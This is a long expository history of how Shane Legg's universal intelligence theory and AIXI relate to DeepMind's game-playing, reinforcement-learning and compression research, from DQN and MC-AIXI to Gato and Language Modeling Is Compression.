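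The introduction through Yudkowsky probably helped Hassabis a good deal, because few investors wanted to pay for research on AGI in 2010 and his previous company had closed after five years of work on a disappointing game. He might still have found an investor without it, since he was on the summit's programme himself and The Kurzweil Library described him as a well-known video game designer.

Universal AI theory affected the founding indirectly. Legg had a place in this network largely because of his thesis, and the network led to the first investor. The theory therefore helped the company get funding, even though Hassabis already had the aim of building general intelligence and nobody had yet written Legg's definition into it. Thiel's own reason for investing was that the plan was contrarian, which would have been equally true of a company built only on Hassabis's neuroscience.

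## Learning many games from reward as DeepMind's first research programme

Two years before DeepMind was founded, Legg described in his thesis how he would train a general agent through artificial evolution, in which a computer generates many candidate agents, keeps the ones that score best and makes varied copies of them. The score has to favour general ability, so Legg suggested basing it on his measure of intelligence. Researchers would begin with trivial problems of pattern recognition and interaction, because simple environments count most in that measure. As the agents learned to solve these, the researchers would slowly add harder problems while checking that the agents could still solve the easy ones. Legg thought this would keep the agents' abilities general, though he said nobody knew how well his measure would work for this purpose.

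In 2011, when DeepMind was already operating, an interviewer collecting Legg's forecasts asked him which achievement would make him expect human-level AI within five years. Legg answered that we would be "getting close" once a machine could learn "a really wide range of games" from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them.

Both passages are about a single agent that accumulates skills. It is much easier to find a method that can learn any one of many games from scratch, because the method can train a new agent for each game, and no agent has to remember or reuse what another learned. Legg's formula also scores agents on learning from scratch, since the agent starts each environment with no memory of the others. DeepMind's first successes came from methods that learned each game separately in this way.

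### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

In September 2011, Legg and Joel Veness published the test that Legg had shown at the Singularity Summit a year earlier. Legg listed DeepMind as his affiliation on the paper. Veness, then at the University of Alberta, had helped build MC-AIXI, a simplified version of AIXI that a computer can run.

Legg and Veness avoid the uncomputable weights in Legg's formula by generating random programs, bit by bit, until each program ends. This produces short programs more often, at the rate the weights require. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, and the shortest adds the most.

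The programs are in BF, a language with eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. On each turn, the program can read the agent's recent actions, and it writes out a reward and an observation. The test scales the reward to between −100 and +100. If a program takes more than 1,000 steps on any turn, the test discards it. About 90% finish in time. The test runs each program twice, once with the signs of the rewards flipped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

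Legg and Veness compared six agents for up to 100,000 turns per program, using 10,000 programs for all but the slowest agent. MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. The best of those three was the self-adjusting rule from Legg's thesis. An agent that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes came fifth, and a random agent came last. In shorter runs the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI lost first place, apparently because its detailed model of the world takes longer to learn. MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it had more time to plan.

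Legg and Veness had expected this order, which is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because an approximation to AIXI ought to do well on a measure where AIXI scores highest. They had also tried only one reference machine, with small changes such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. They were somewhat encouraged that the first machine they tried had worked.

The value of a high score was less clear. Legg and Veness found the very short sampled programs dull and many of the 30-symbol ones incomprehensible. In a related test by other researchers, people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. Legg and Veness suspected that that test's environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They considered a reference machine that resembled the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that likely environments would resemble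 problems people face. But they thought it would be far harder to build, and chose a very simple machine for their first tests.

### Why Atari games replaced random programs

The Atari 2600 is a games console from 1977. In 2012 Veness and three colleagues at or near the University of Alberta released software that connects AI agents to its games. Their paper, *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012), cites Hutter's book and Legg's thesis among the attempts to define general AI formally, but it doesn't use Legg's measure to test generality. They wanted test environments that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems an agent might face in practice, and made by someone independent of the researchers. The console had over 500 games, designed to entertain people without learning algorithms in mind.

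Bellemare and colleagues discuss Legg and Veness's test and call such tests general and conceptually clean. But they say it is still hard to specify sufficiently interesting environments, and that these tests need much more work before they are as practical as existing games. Veness co-wrote both papers, so he was partly judging his own work.

Others close to the theory, including Legg's co-supervisor Schmidhuber, were also turning to games. In September 2011, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber pointed out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that Legg's definition still works as a measure of intelligence when it covers a smaller set of environments. People who knew the theory well could therefore replace all computable environments with a set of games without abandoning the theory.

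The console also suits the agent-and-environment framework. The agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. A modern computer can run a game up to 100 times faster than a person could play it, so agents can practise a lot in little time.

Bellemare and colleagues also addressed the risk of adjusting a method to suit only the games used to test it. They tuned their agents on five games and then ran them on 50 others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games and much worse on the rest. Across all 55 games, learning agents beat simple fixed or random strategies in 40. In Tennis, the best strategy was not to play, because this avoided losing points.

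### How the deep Q-network learned

DeepMind's first well-known result came in December 2013. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined Q-learning, which dates from 1989, with a neural network, a program whose many adjustable numbers change as it learns. Such networks had recently made great progress in recognising images. The resulting agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned in five steps that it repeated millions of times:

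1. The program turns the last four screen images grey, shrinks them, crops them to 84 by 84 pixels and passes them to the network. Several images are needed to show which way a ball is moving.
2. The network produces a number for each joystick action the game allows. This Q-value estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.
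3. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. It also acts at random some of the time, always at first and then less and less often, down to 10% after a million frames. This way it tries moves that it would not otherwise have chosen.
4. The agent stores the images, its action, the reward and the images that followed. Its memory holds the last million frames.
5. The program picks 32 stored moments at random. For each one, it adds the reward the agent received to the discounted best Q-value of the next situation, and adjusts the network so that its old estimate moves towards this total.

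In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 5, the ball then knocks out a brick for 1 point, and the best Q-value on the next screen is also 5. If the discount is 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the program slightly raises its estimate for moving left. The total is partly a guess, but it includes one real reward, and over many repetitions the real rewards correct the estimates.

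Earlier researchers had found that combining Q-learning with neural networks could make the estimates diverge. Experience replay, which trains the network on past moments drawn at random from memory, helps with this. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would learn from a very narrow set of examples. The agent's choices also determine what it sees. If it starts to prefer moving left, it mostly gets examples from the left side of the screen, which can reinforce a bad habit. Random samples from a long memory reduce both effects. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the researchers turned replay off.

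Mnih and colleagues credit experience replay to Long-Ji Lin's 1993 work on robots. Neuroscientists have observed a similar replay of experience in the hippocampus, which Hassabis had studied.

DQN tests the claim that one design can learn many tasks from reward, but it doesn't support the claim that this ability depends mainly on good prediction. Unlike AIXI, DQN doesn't predict the next screen. It only estimates how much reward each action will bring. Mnih and colleagues start from a framework as general as Legg's, in which a game's score may depend on everything that has happened so far, but they give the network only the last four images.

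### The scores in 2013 and 2015

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN separately on seven games with the same network design and settings. The one exception was Space Invaders, where the agent chose an action every third frame instead of every fourth because the blinking lasers would otherwise have been invisible to it. The human scores are the median for an expert player after about two hours on each game. The last column below applies the formula Google Research later used, in which random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%.

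| Game | Random play | Best earlier reinforcement learner | DQN | Human | DQN relative to the human (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
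| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the earlier reinforcement learners on every game and the human on three. The median of the last column is 53%, below human level, but Breakout alone pulls the average up to 143%. Mnih and colleagues say the three worst games require a strategy that extends over a long time. In Seaquest, for example, the player commands a submarine and must pick up swimmers and surface before the air runs out, which means planning well beyond the next few seconds.

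DQN learned to recognise what mattered on the Seaquest screen. Its estimate of future reward jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as a torpedo was about to hit the enemy and fell back once it was gone. The network learned this from pixels and points alone, without being told what an enemy was.

*Nature* published an improved version in February 2015 under the title *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. DeepMind had extended the test to 49 games, again using the same network design and settings for all of them but training a new network for each game. A second copy of the network, updated only occasionally, now supplied the estimates used in the fifth step, which made learning more stable. DQN scored more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. It reached 2,539% in Video Pinball and 0% in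 Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of moves before scoring. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days of play, while the tester had about two hours of practice.

The 2013 paper cites nothing by Legg or Hutter. The 2015 paper cites their article on universal intelligence when it describes a single algorithm that can develop many abilities as a central goal of general AI. Legg and Hassabis are its last two authors, and Veness and Marc Bellemare are among the others. The citation is much better evidence of the theory's influence than anything from the founding, because it links a company paper's aim to Legg's own definition. However, it is only one citation, and the paper does not use his formula.

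### From a new agent for every game to one agent for many

DeepMind's later systems differ in whether one trained agent handles many tasks or one method produces a new agent for each.

| System | Year | Tasks | One agent or many | Transfer to new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 49 Atari games | A new network for each game | Not tested |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | Chess, shogi and Go | A new network for each game | Not tested |
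| MuZero | 2019 | The same three and 57 Atari games | A new network for each game | Not tested |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 57 Atari games | A new network for each game | Not tested |
| XLand agents | 2021 | Millions of tasks in one simulated world | One agent | Yes, within that world |
| Gato | 2022 | 604 tasks | One network | Partly, after further training |
| Gemini 4 Argon agents | 2026 | Minecraft, by a general-purpose model | Four copies of one model | Yes, from general training |

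AlphaZero was given the rules of each game but no human games to study, and it learned by playing against itself and looking ahead through possible moves. After nine hours of training in chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and won 155 and lost 6. MuZero didn't need the rules, because it learned its own model of each game and used that to plan. The model predicted only what mattered for choosing a move, such as the coming reward, rather than the whole screen. Combining a learned model with planning is closer to AIXI than DQN was, though AlphaZero and MuZero still had to be trained from scratch for each new game.

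Agent57 is named after the 57 games commonly used in Atari tests, and *Agent57* (2020) reports that it beat the human benchmark on all of them. A component that *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls a meta-controller chooses how much the agent explores. Exploration matters in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent that only repeats what has worked never finds the first reward.

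Agent57 needed an enormous amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it scored about 3,100 in the game Alien after one billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion, which would take a person more than 47 years to play at the console's 60 frames a second. The agent introduced in 2022 scored about 84,000 in Alien after one billion frames, 27 times Agent57's score at the same stage. That is still roughly six months of play, compared with a person's two hours of practice.

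*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had come to evaluate their Atari agents in quite different ways, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. It also proposed making the console sometimes ignore the agent's latest choice and repeat the previous action, because an agent can succeed with a memorised sequence of moves if a game always unfolds the same way. Mnih and colleagues had already noticed that an earlier evolutionary method exploited design flaws in this way. Veness, a co-author of the 2017 paper, worked at DeepMind by then, and his email address there began with "AIXI".

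The XLand agents were the first in this series to come close to following the advice in Legg's thesis. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world with simple physics, much like the more realistic reference machine that Legg and Veness had considered in 2011. A program generated games in it, such as hiding from another player or bringing objects together, and kept giving each agent tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Each agent practised on about 3.4 million different tasks during training. The agents could then make progress on games that researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. This transfer was limited to tasks with the same body, controls and physics.

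Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, handled a wider range of tasks. It played Atari games, described pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on 450 of its 604 tasks. Gato learned these tasks by imitating recorded data rather than from reward, though much of that data came from specialist agents that had learned from reward. In a transfer test on four held-out tasks, training on other tasks helped with some but not with the Atari game Boxing.

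In 2024 DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that sees only the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows written instructions in several commercial video games. On average, a version trained on all the games but one did nearly as well on the remaining game as a version trained only on that game. SIMA fits Legg's 2011 milestone better than any earlier system because it learns from raw perception and transfers what it learns. But it learned mainly by imitating human players, and it carried out tasks lasting about ten seconds rather than whole games.

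The newest case involves no training on a particular game. In October 2026 three Google DeepMind researchers reported that four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose AI model, had finished Minecraft without human help, gathering materials, making tools and killing the Ender Dragon, the game's last opponent. The agents took a little over 27 hours and died 605 times, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. They settled into different jobs without being assigned roles, with one mostly making tools while another gathered food. They wrote 2,783 programs, and the run cost 810 dollars at the lower of Google's two prices.

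This is a striking example of a general model doing well in a game it wasn't built to play. But Gemini had presumably read a great deal about Minecraft, so the agents didn't have to discover the game as DQN had to discover Breakout. They also didn't play from the screen. According to CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana*, they controlled their characters through a software library that gave them structured information about their surroundings, they played on the easy setting, and the researchers documented only one run. The agents transferred knowledge well but didn't learn from raw perception, so they don't clearly meet Legg's milestone either.

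### "Reward is enough"

The games programme assumed that an agent could learn whatever it needed from a score. In 2021 four researchers with DeepMind ties (David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton) turned this working assumption into a claim about intelligence in general, in a paper called *Reward is enough*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a rich environment, an agent needs many abilities to collect a lot of reward, even if the reward itself is simple.
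2. The natural world, or a sufficiently rich simulation, calls for all the abilities that we associate with intelligence.
3. A sufficiently powerful agent that learns from reward by trial and error will acquire the abilities its environment calls for.
4. Maximising reward is therefore enough to account for intelligence, and could be a route to AGI.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) retells the example of a squirrel that hides nuts. The squirrel uses movement, memory, perception, knowledge and social skill, all of which help keep it from going hungry, so it needs no separate reward for having a good memory.

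This closely resembles Legg's argument that reasoning, planning and learning are means of achieving goals, so a definition of intelligence needn't list them. But Sutton had his own version of the idea, called the reward hypothesis. He proposed that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) combines this with McCarthy's description of intelligence, without relying on Legg's definition. Silver had studied under Sutton, so *Reward is enough* is weak evidence that universal AI theory influenced DeepMind.

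Some critics doubt that a single number can express every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. Two outcomes are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, as some people feel about two very different careers. Two values are incommensurable if no amount of one makes up for the other. Suppose a company wants an agent that never lies, however much money a lie would make. If the designers give the agent 1 point per pound and take away 1,000 points for each lie, the agent gains from any lie that earns more than 1,000 pounds, and a larger penalty only raises that threshold.

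*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that a single reward can represent an agent's preferences only if they meet certain conditions. For example, the agent must be able to rank any two outcomes, and no outcome can matter so much that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. The agent that never lies breaks the second condition, so a single reward can't represent its goal exactly.

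This objection weakens *Reward is enough* less than it weakens Sutton's hypothesis. The paper's claim requires only that some reward would lead an agent to develop intelligence, and such a reward could exist even if many other goals can't be expressed as a single number. A squirrel might be intelligent because of hunger alone, although a human moral code couldn't be written as a hunger signal. The objection matters more to someone who wants to give an intelligent machine the right goals, which is a different problem from making it intelligent.

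In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) dispute the claim about intelligence itself. They argue that weighing conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence, and that an agent maximising a single number may not learn to do it. They propose giving agents a separate reward for each objective. A delivery robot, for example, could then learn about speed and safety separately, and its owner could later change the balance between them without retraining it.

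A defender of a single reward can answer that any agent must eventually choose one action, so it has to weigh its objectives against each other somehow. The defender can add that an agent with a single reward could develop separate internal goals on its own, a possibility Vamplew and colleagues consider. *On the universal definition of intelligence* notes that separate rewards are complex to design and that each type has its own problems. Vamplew and colleagues make a good case that separate rewards are useful, but they don't show that a single reward can't produce intelligence. They add that even if a single reward could lead to AGI, it would make harmful outcomes much more likely.

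Another objection is that the hypothesis is trivial. Whatever a squirrel does, someone can invent a reward that it maximises, for example by giving it a point for doing exactly that. Leike and Hutter similarly constructed an environment that rewards exactly what a given agent does. If any behaviour counts as maximising reward, then saying that an animal maximises reward doesn't explain its behaviour. *Reward is not enough* (2022) concludes that reward maximisation neither explains the observations nor helps us think about intelligence, and that its successes come from a limited class of applications.

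This complaint doesn't apply if the reward is simple and fixed in advance. The hypothesis then predicts that the agent will learn abilities nobody rewarded directly. DQN's response to enemies in Seaquest is a small example, because the designers rewarded only points. But the same agent scored only 6% of the human level on that game. With that method and amount of practice, reward was enough for it to learn to recognise enemies but not to plan over the long term. A stronger method might do better, as Agent57 did, but the hypothesis sets no limit on how strong the method may need to be, which makes it very hard to refute.

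Later systems weaken the case for learning from reward as practical advice. Gato and SIMA learned mainly by imitation, and Gemini learned from a vast amount of human writing before researchers had it play Minecraft. Singh, one of the four researchers who made the case for reward, was also one of the three behind the Minecraft experiment. Researchers do use reward to improve such models after they have learned from text, but the broadest systems learned first from what people had already written or done.

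### What the games kept of Legg's measure

The Atari programme kept the demand for generality. DeepMind judged DQN by how many games the same design could learn, and did not try to build the best possible Breakout player. The programme also kept the ideas that the agent should be guided only by reward and should learn from scratch, with no prior knowledge of any game. Reinforcement learning researchers already used rewards and often began from scratch, so the demand for generality is the best sign of Legg's influence. That demand wasn't only his, though, because Bellemare and colleagues traced the same aim to several other research traditions.

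DeepMind dropped most of the formula. Legg's measure covers every computable environment, while the Atari test covers a few dozen. Legg's measure also counts the reward an agent earns while it is still learning, so slow learners score lower. Atari scores usually come from a finished agent, so an agent can practise for 47 years without a penalty.

DeepMind also dropped the weights and counted every game equally, which was probably the largest change. A cartridge for the Atari 2600 typically held 2 to 4 kilobytes of code, and 2 kilobytes is 16,384 bits. If the console itself served as the reference machine, a game of that length would have a weight of about 1 divided by a number with more than 4,900 digits. Even if the game were compressed to a tenth of its length, that number would have almost 500 digits. By Legg's formula, an agent that mastered every Atari game and failed at everything else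 would score practically nothing, as Deep Blue does. DeepMind's researchers were following Legg's sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments, and would have worked on much simpler problems if they had followed his formula.

Legg had also wanted an absolute scale of intelligence, but the Atari scores were relative to human play. A score of 100% meant playing as well as one professional games tester, on games designed for human eyes and hands.

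## Prediction and compression: attempts to approximate the ideal agent

DeepMind's first Atari agent did not predict or plan the way AIXI does. Researchers outside the company had meanwhile built a program, modelled on AIXI, that does both. Two of them, Joel Veness and Marcus Hutter, later worked at DeepMind, where they and several colleagues studied how closely a real machine can approach Solomonoff's predictor. That research plainly comes from universal AI theory, but it is much less clear whether the theory influenced the large language models that DeepMind built later.

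### AIXI's equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action that AIXI takes at time t as:

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, and m is the number of further turns the agent considers, which takes the place of a discount. The round brackets after each maximum or sum sign show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, outputs exactly what the agent has seen so far, followed by one particular future. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The agent chooses at each maximum sign, and the environment responds at each of the other sums.

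Suppose AIXI considers only its next action, and only two programs fit its history. A 3-bit program, with weight 1/8, gives a reward of 1 for going left and nothing for going right. A 5-bit program, with weight 1/32, gives nothing for left and 10 for right. The weighted reward is 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 for left and 1/32 × 10 = 0.3125 for right. AIXI therefore goes right, even though the program that rewards this has only a quarter of the other's weight. If it looked further ahead, it would also take into account that either move would reveal which program was running, so it could collect the best available reward from the second turn on.

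Veness and colleagues call the last sum learning and everything before it planning. No computer can carry out either part in full. Exhaustive planning becomes infeasible within a few turns. In the version of Pacman they used, an action takes 2 bits and each observation and reward together take 24, so four turns allow up to 2^104 combinations, about 2 followed by 31 zeros. A search with no limit on m would never end.

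### What computable predictors can't do

In the fifth chapter of his thesis, Legg asked how closely a computer program could approximate Solomonoff's predictor. In his generous test, the program has unlimited time, memory and data, and guesses each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it. It counts as having learned the sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point.

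No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each binary digit it predicts, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. If the predictor gives probabilities instead, the program can output whichever digit is assigned the lower probability. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem only because it is incomputable, so no program can calculate its predictions and output the opposite.

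Legg proves that a predictor that learns every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence a program of 10,000 bits or less can generate must be at least about 10,000 bits long. The contrary sequence, on which the predictor fails, can be generated by a program made up of the predictor's own code and a few extra instructions. That program must be longer than 10,000 bits, so the predictor can't be much shorter than that.

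He also shows that a predictor of roughly this length exists. It uses a little over 10,000 bits to store one number, the count of programs up to 10,000 bits long that produce digits forever. It runs all the programs up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough digits, and then follows one that agrees with the data. But no general procedure can find the number.

Despite these results, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a long random string repeated forever has a high Kolmogorov complexity, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. Legg's theorem rules out only a short program that learns every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

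Legg then proves that beyond a certain complexity, no one can prove of any particular predictor that it has this power. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found one showing that some predictor learns every sequence of up to a million bits, and then print that predictor. The program would be short, since it needs only a fixed part and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. But the shortest description of any such predictor is about a million bits long, so a short program can't print it. The search therefore never succeeds, which means the proof doesn't exist. Legg thinks such proofs become impossible at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

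He concluded that work on very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour" at some point. He applied this to reinforcement learning too, because an agent must predict future rewards, explicitly or implicitly, to choose well. Someone who accepted these proofs in 2008 would have had a reason to build and test systems rather than look for an elegant formula. DeepMind's work fits this, but most AI researchers also worked this way, without relying on Gödel's theorem.

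### The loophole and Legg's guess

Legg found that the sequences responsible for these problems are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence whose first n digits can be computed in fewer than 2^n steps. To predict the nth digit, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one whose output matches the data so far.

This predictor is useless in practice. At the fiftieth digit it needs about 2^102 steps, which would have taken the fastest computer of 2008 around 160 million years. Legg saw that a useful theory would have to limit both the time needed to generate the sequence and the predictor's resources, which would make the mathematics much harder.

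In his last chapter, Legg reviewed others' attempts to scale AIXI down. One version by Hutter limits the size and running time of the programs it considers, but it still needs impossibly large resources. Another, by Jan Poland and Hutter, did run, but only on repeated games in which each of two players chooses between two moves, and it looked eight turns ahead. Legg thought researchers should aim to predict sequences that don't take too much computation to generate, though nobody knew how best to characterise them.

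He guessed that the breakthrough would instead come from an efficient new prediction algorithm. Whatever that algorithm could easily model would then define a natural measure of complexity. He listed artificial neural networks, Bayesian networks and reasoning engines among a dozen or so techniques that might suddenly advance, but didn't favour any one of them.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

MC-AIXI, the program that Veness and colleagues built, keeps AIXI's division into learning and planning but replaces each part with something a computer can run. They describe it as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. David Silver was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the others worked at universities and research institutes in Australia.

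For learning, they replace the set of all programs with a set of prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. In one of their examples, the next bit has a 0.3 probability of being 1 when the last two bits were 1 and then 0. The program learns these probabilities by counting. After *b* ones and *a* zeros in a given situation, it estimates the probability of a 1 next as (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which is 0.7 after three 1s and one 0.

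MC-AIXI averages the predictions of all trees up to a fixed depth, weighting each by how well it has predicted and how simple its shape is. The weight halves for each additional bit needed to describe the shape. This is Solomonoff's scheme with trees in place of programs. Computing the average tree by tree would take far too long, but context tree weighting, an existing compression method, reuses the parts that trees have in common to get the exact average in a number of steps proportional to the depth. Legg had mentioned this method in his thesis as a practical tool for prediction, but warned that such compressors find some regularities and miss others.

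MC-AIXI plans by sampling possible futures instead of listing them all, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. In each sample it tries a series of actions and uses its model of the world to generate the responses. It favours actions that did well in earlier samples but sometimes returns to ones it has rarely tried. It records the average reward that followed each action, and with enough samples these averages approach the values a complete search would give.

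Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine small problems without telling it the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door and gains 10 for finding the gold. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. If it listens once and opens the door where it didn't hear the tiger, it loses 6.5 points on average. After two reports that agree, it is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door gains about 6.7 points on average. A good player therefore listens more than once before opening a door. The table shows how much experience and search the program needed to play close to perfectly.

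| Problem | Turns of experience | Sampled futures per decision | Search time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, played with three cards | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

MC-AIXI matched or beat two rival learning programs on every problem where they were compared. Pacman was the hardest problem, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only the walls around it and any ghosts or food in its line of sight, though it could also sense whether food was nearby. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

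One experiment bears on Legg's view that prediction is the core of intelligence. Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a much cruder planner that looks carefully only at the next action. This made little or no difference on most of the problems, so a good model of the world mattered more than deep planning. The exception was a harder version of the tiger problem, in which the agent has to stand up before it can open a door. There the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They attribute the pattern to the modest problems they chose, which seems right, since chess would probably have given a different result.

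MC-AIXI's main weakness was how little information it could use. In Pacman it could look back only about 96 bits, less than four turns. Veness and colleagues said it was unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. DeepMind's Atari network took in 28,224 pixel values at once. Anyone who wanted an agent to learn from a screen therefore had a good practical reason to start from a neural network instead, even if they admired the theory behind MC-AIXI.

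Silver helped develop MC-AIXI, but the dates don't support the idea that AlphaZero, DeepMind's later game-playing program, got its tree search from AIXI. The search in MC-AIXI extends a method published in 2006 that programmers were already using for Go, and Silver co-wrote a 2007 paper on improving it. Both programs use ideas from the same research on search, which MC-AIXI's designers adapted to AIXI.

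### Compression research at DeepMind

By 2023 Hutter, Veness and Laurent Orseau, another researcher in universal AI, were all working at Google DeepMind. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023), the best-known paper from this line of work, argues that predicting data well and compressing it well are the same problem. All three were among its twelve authors, eleven of whom worked at the company.

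Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that occurs, divides that share in the same way for the next symbol, and so on. At the end it writes a binary number inside the remaining interval. Likely symbols hardly shrink the interval, so they take few bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a symbol with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

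Delétang and colleagues illustrate this with the word "AIXI". Their example predictor gives the first letter a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. It gives the second letter 0.6, which narrows the interval to between 0.09 and 0.36. The whole word takes 7 bits, compared with 32 in ordinary text storage.

Developers train a language model to give a higher probability to the text that comes next. In doing so, they reduce the total number of bits that arithmetic coding would need to encode the text, so training a language model is training a compressor. Delétang and colleagues connect this to the theory of universal AI. If a compressor could always find the shortest program that produces the data, the corresponding predictor would be Solomonoff's.

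They then tested language models on one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image fragments and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. One of the models was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose compressor | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
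| PNG, designed for images | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla comes out ahead on either set. Its developers had trained it on web text, books and computer code, not on pictures or sound. With its parameters fixed, it has to pick up an image's regularities within each 2,048-byte piece. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. Chinchilla had far more parameters and far more varied training data, so this comparison can't show which of the two made it general.

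These figures leave out the size of the compressor, which matters to the theory because Solomonoff's weights depend on program length. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and including it brings the compressed text to 14,008% of the original size. LZMA2, a standard compressor, reduces the text to 23% when it works on the whole file at once. At these rates, Chinchilla would beat LZMA2 only on more than about 950 gigabytes of text. Delétang and colleagues found in smaller tests that every dataset has a best model size, beyond which a larger model adds more to the total size than it saves through better compression. The compression argument therefore supports larger models only if the data grow too.

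Legg didn't co-write this paper, but he took part in related research. He and Veness both contributed to *Meta-learning of sequential strategies* (2019), and he, Hutter and Veness worked together on *Neural networks and the Chomsky hierarchy* (2023), a study of the kinds of formal pattern that networks can learn. He was evidently still interested in the theory after more than a decade of running a company.

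### Training networks on random programs

DeepMind researchers also tried to teach a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor directly. Suppose they train a network on many sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias. The network can't memorise the bias of a coin it has never seen, so it can predict well only by learning to count heads and tails and adjust its guesses as each sequence continues. In the ideal case, it averages the predictions for all possible coins, weighting each coin by how common it was in training and how well it fits the tosses so far.

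If random programs generate the sequences, with shorter programs turning up more often, the same reasoning leads to Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, who included Hutter, Orseau and Veness, tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They limited the length and running time of the programs, much as Legg had recommended studying sequences that don't take too much computation. They concluded that such data are valuable for training and can teach networks general prediction strategies. Legg and Veness had also sampled random programs, but for an intelligence test rather than for training.

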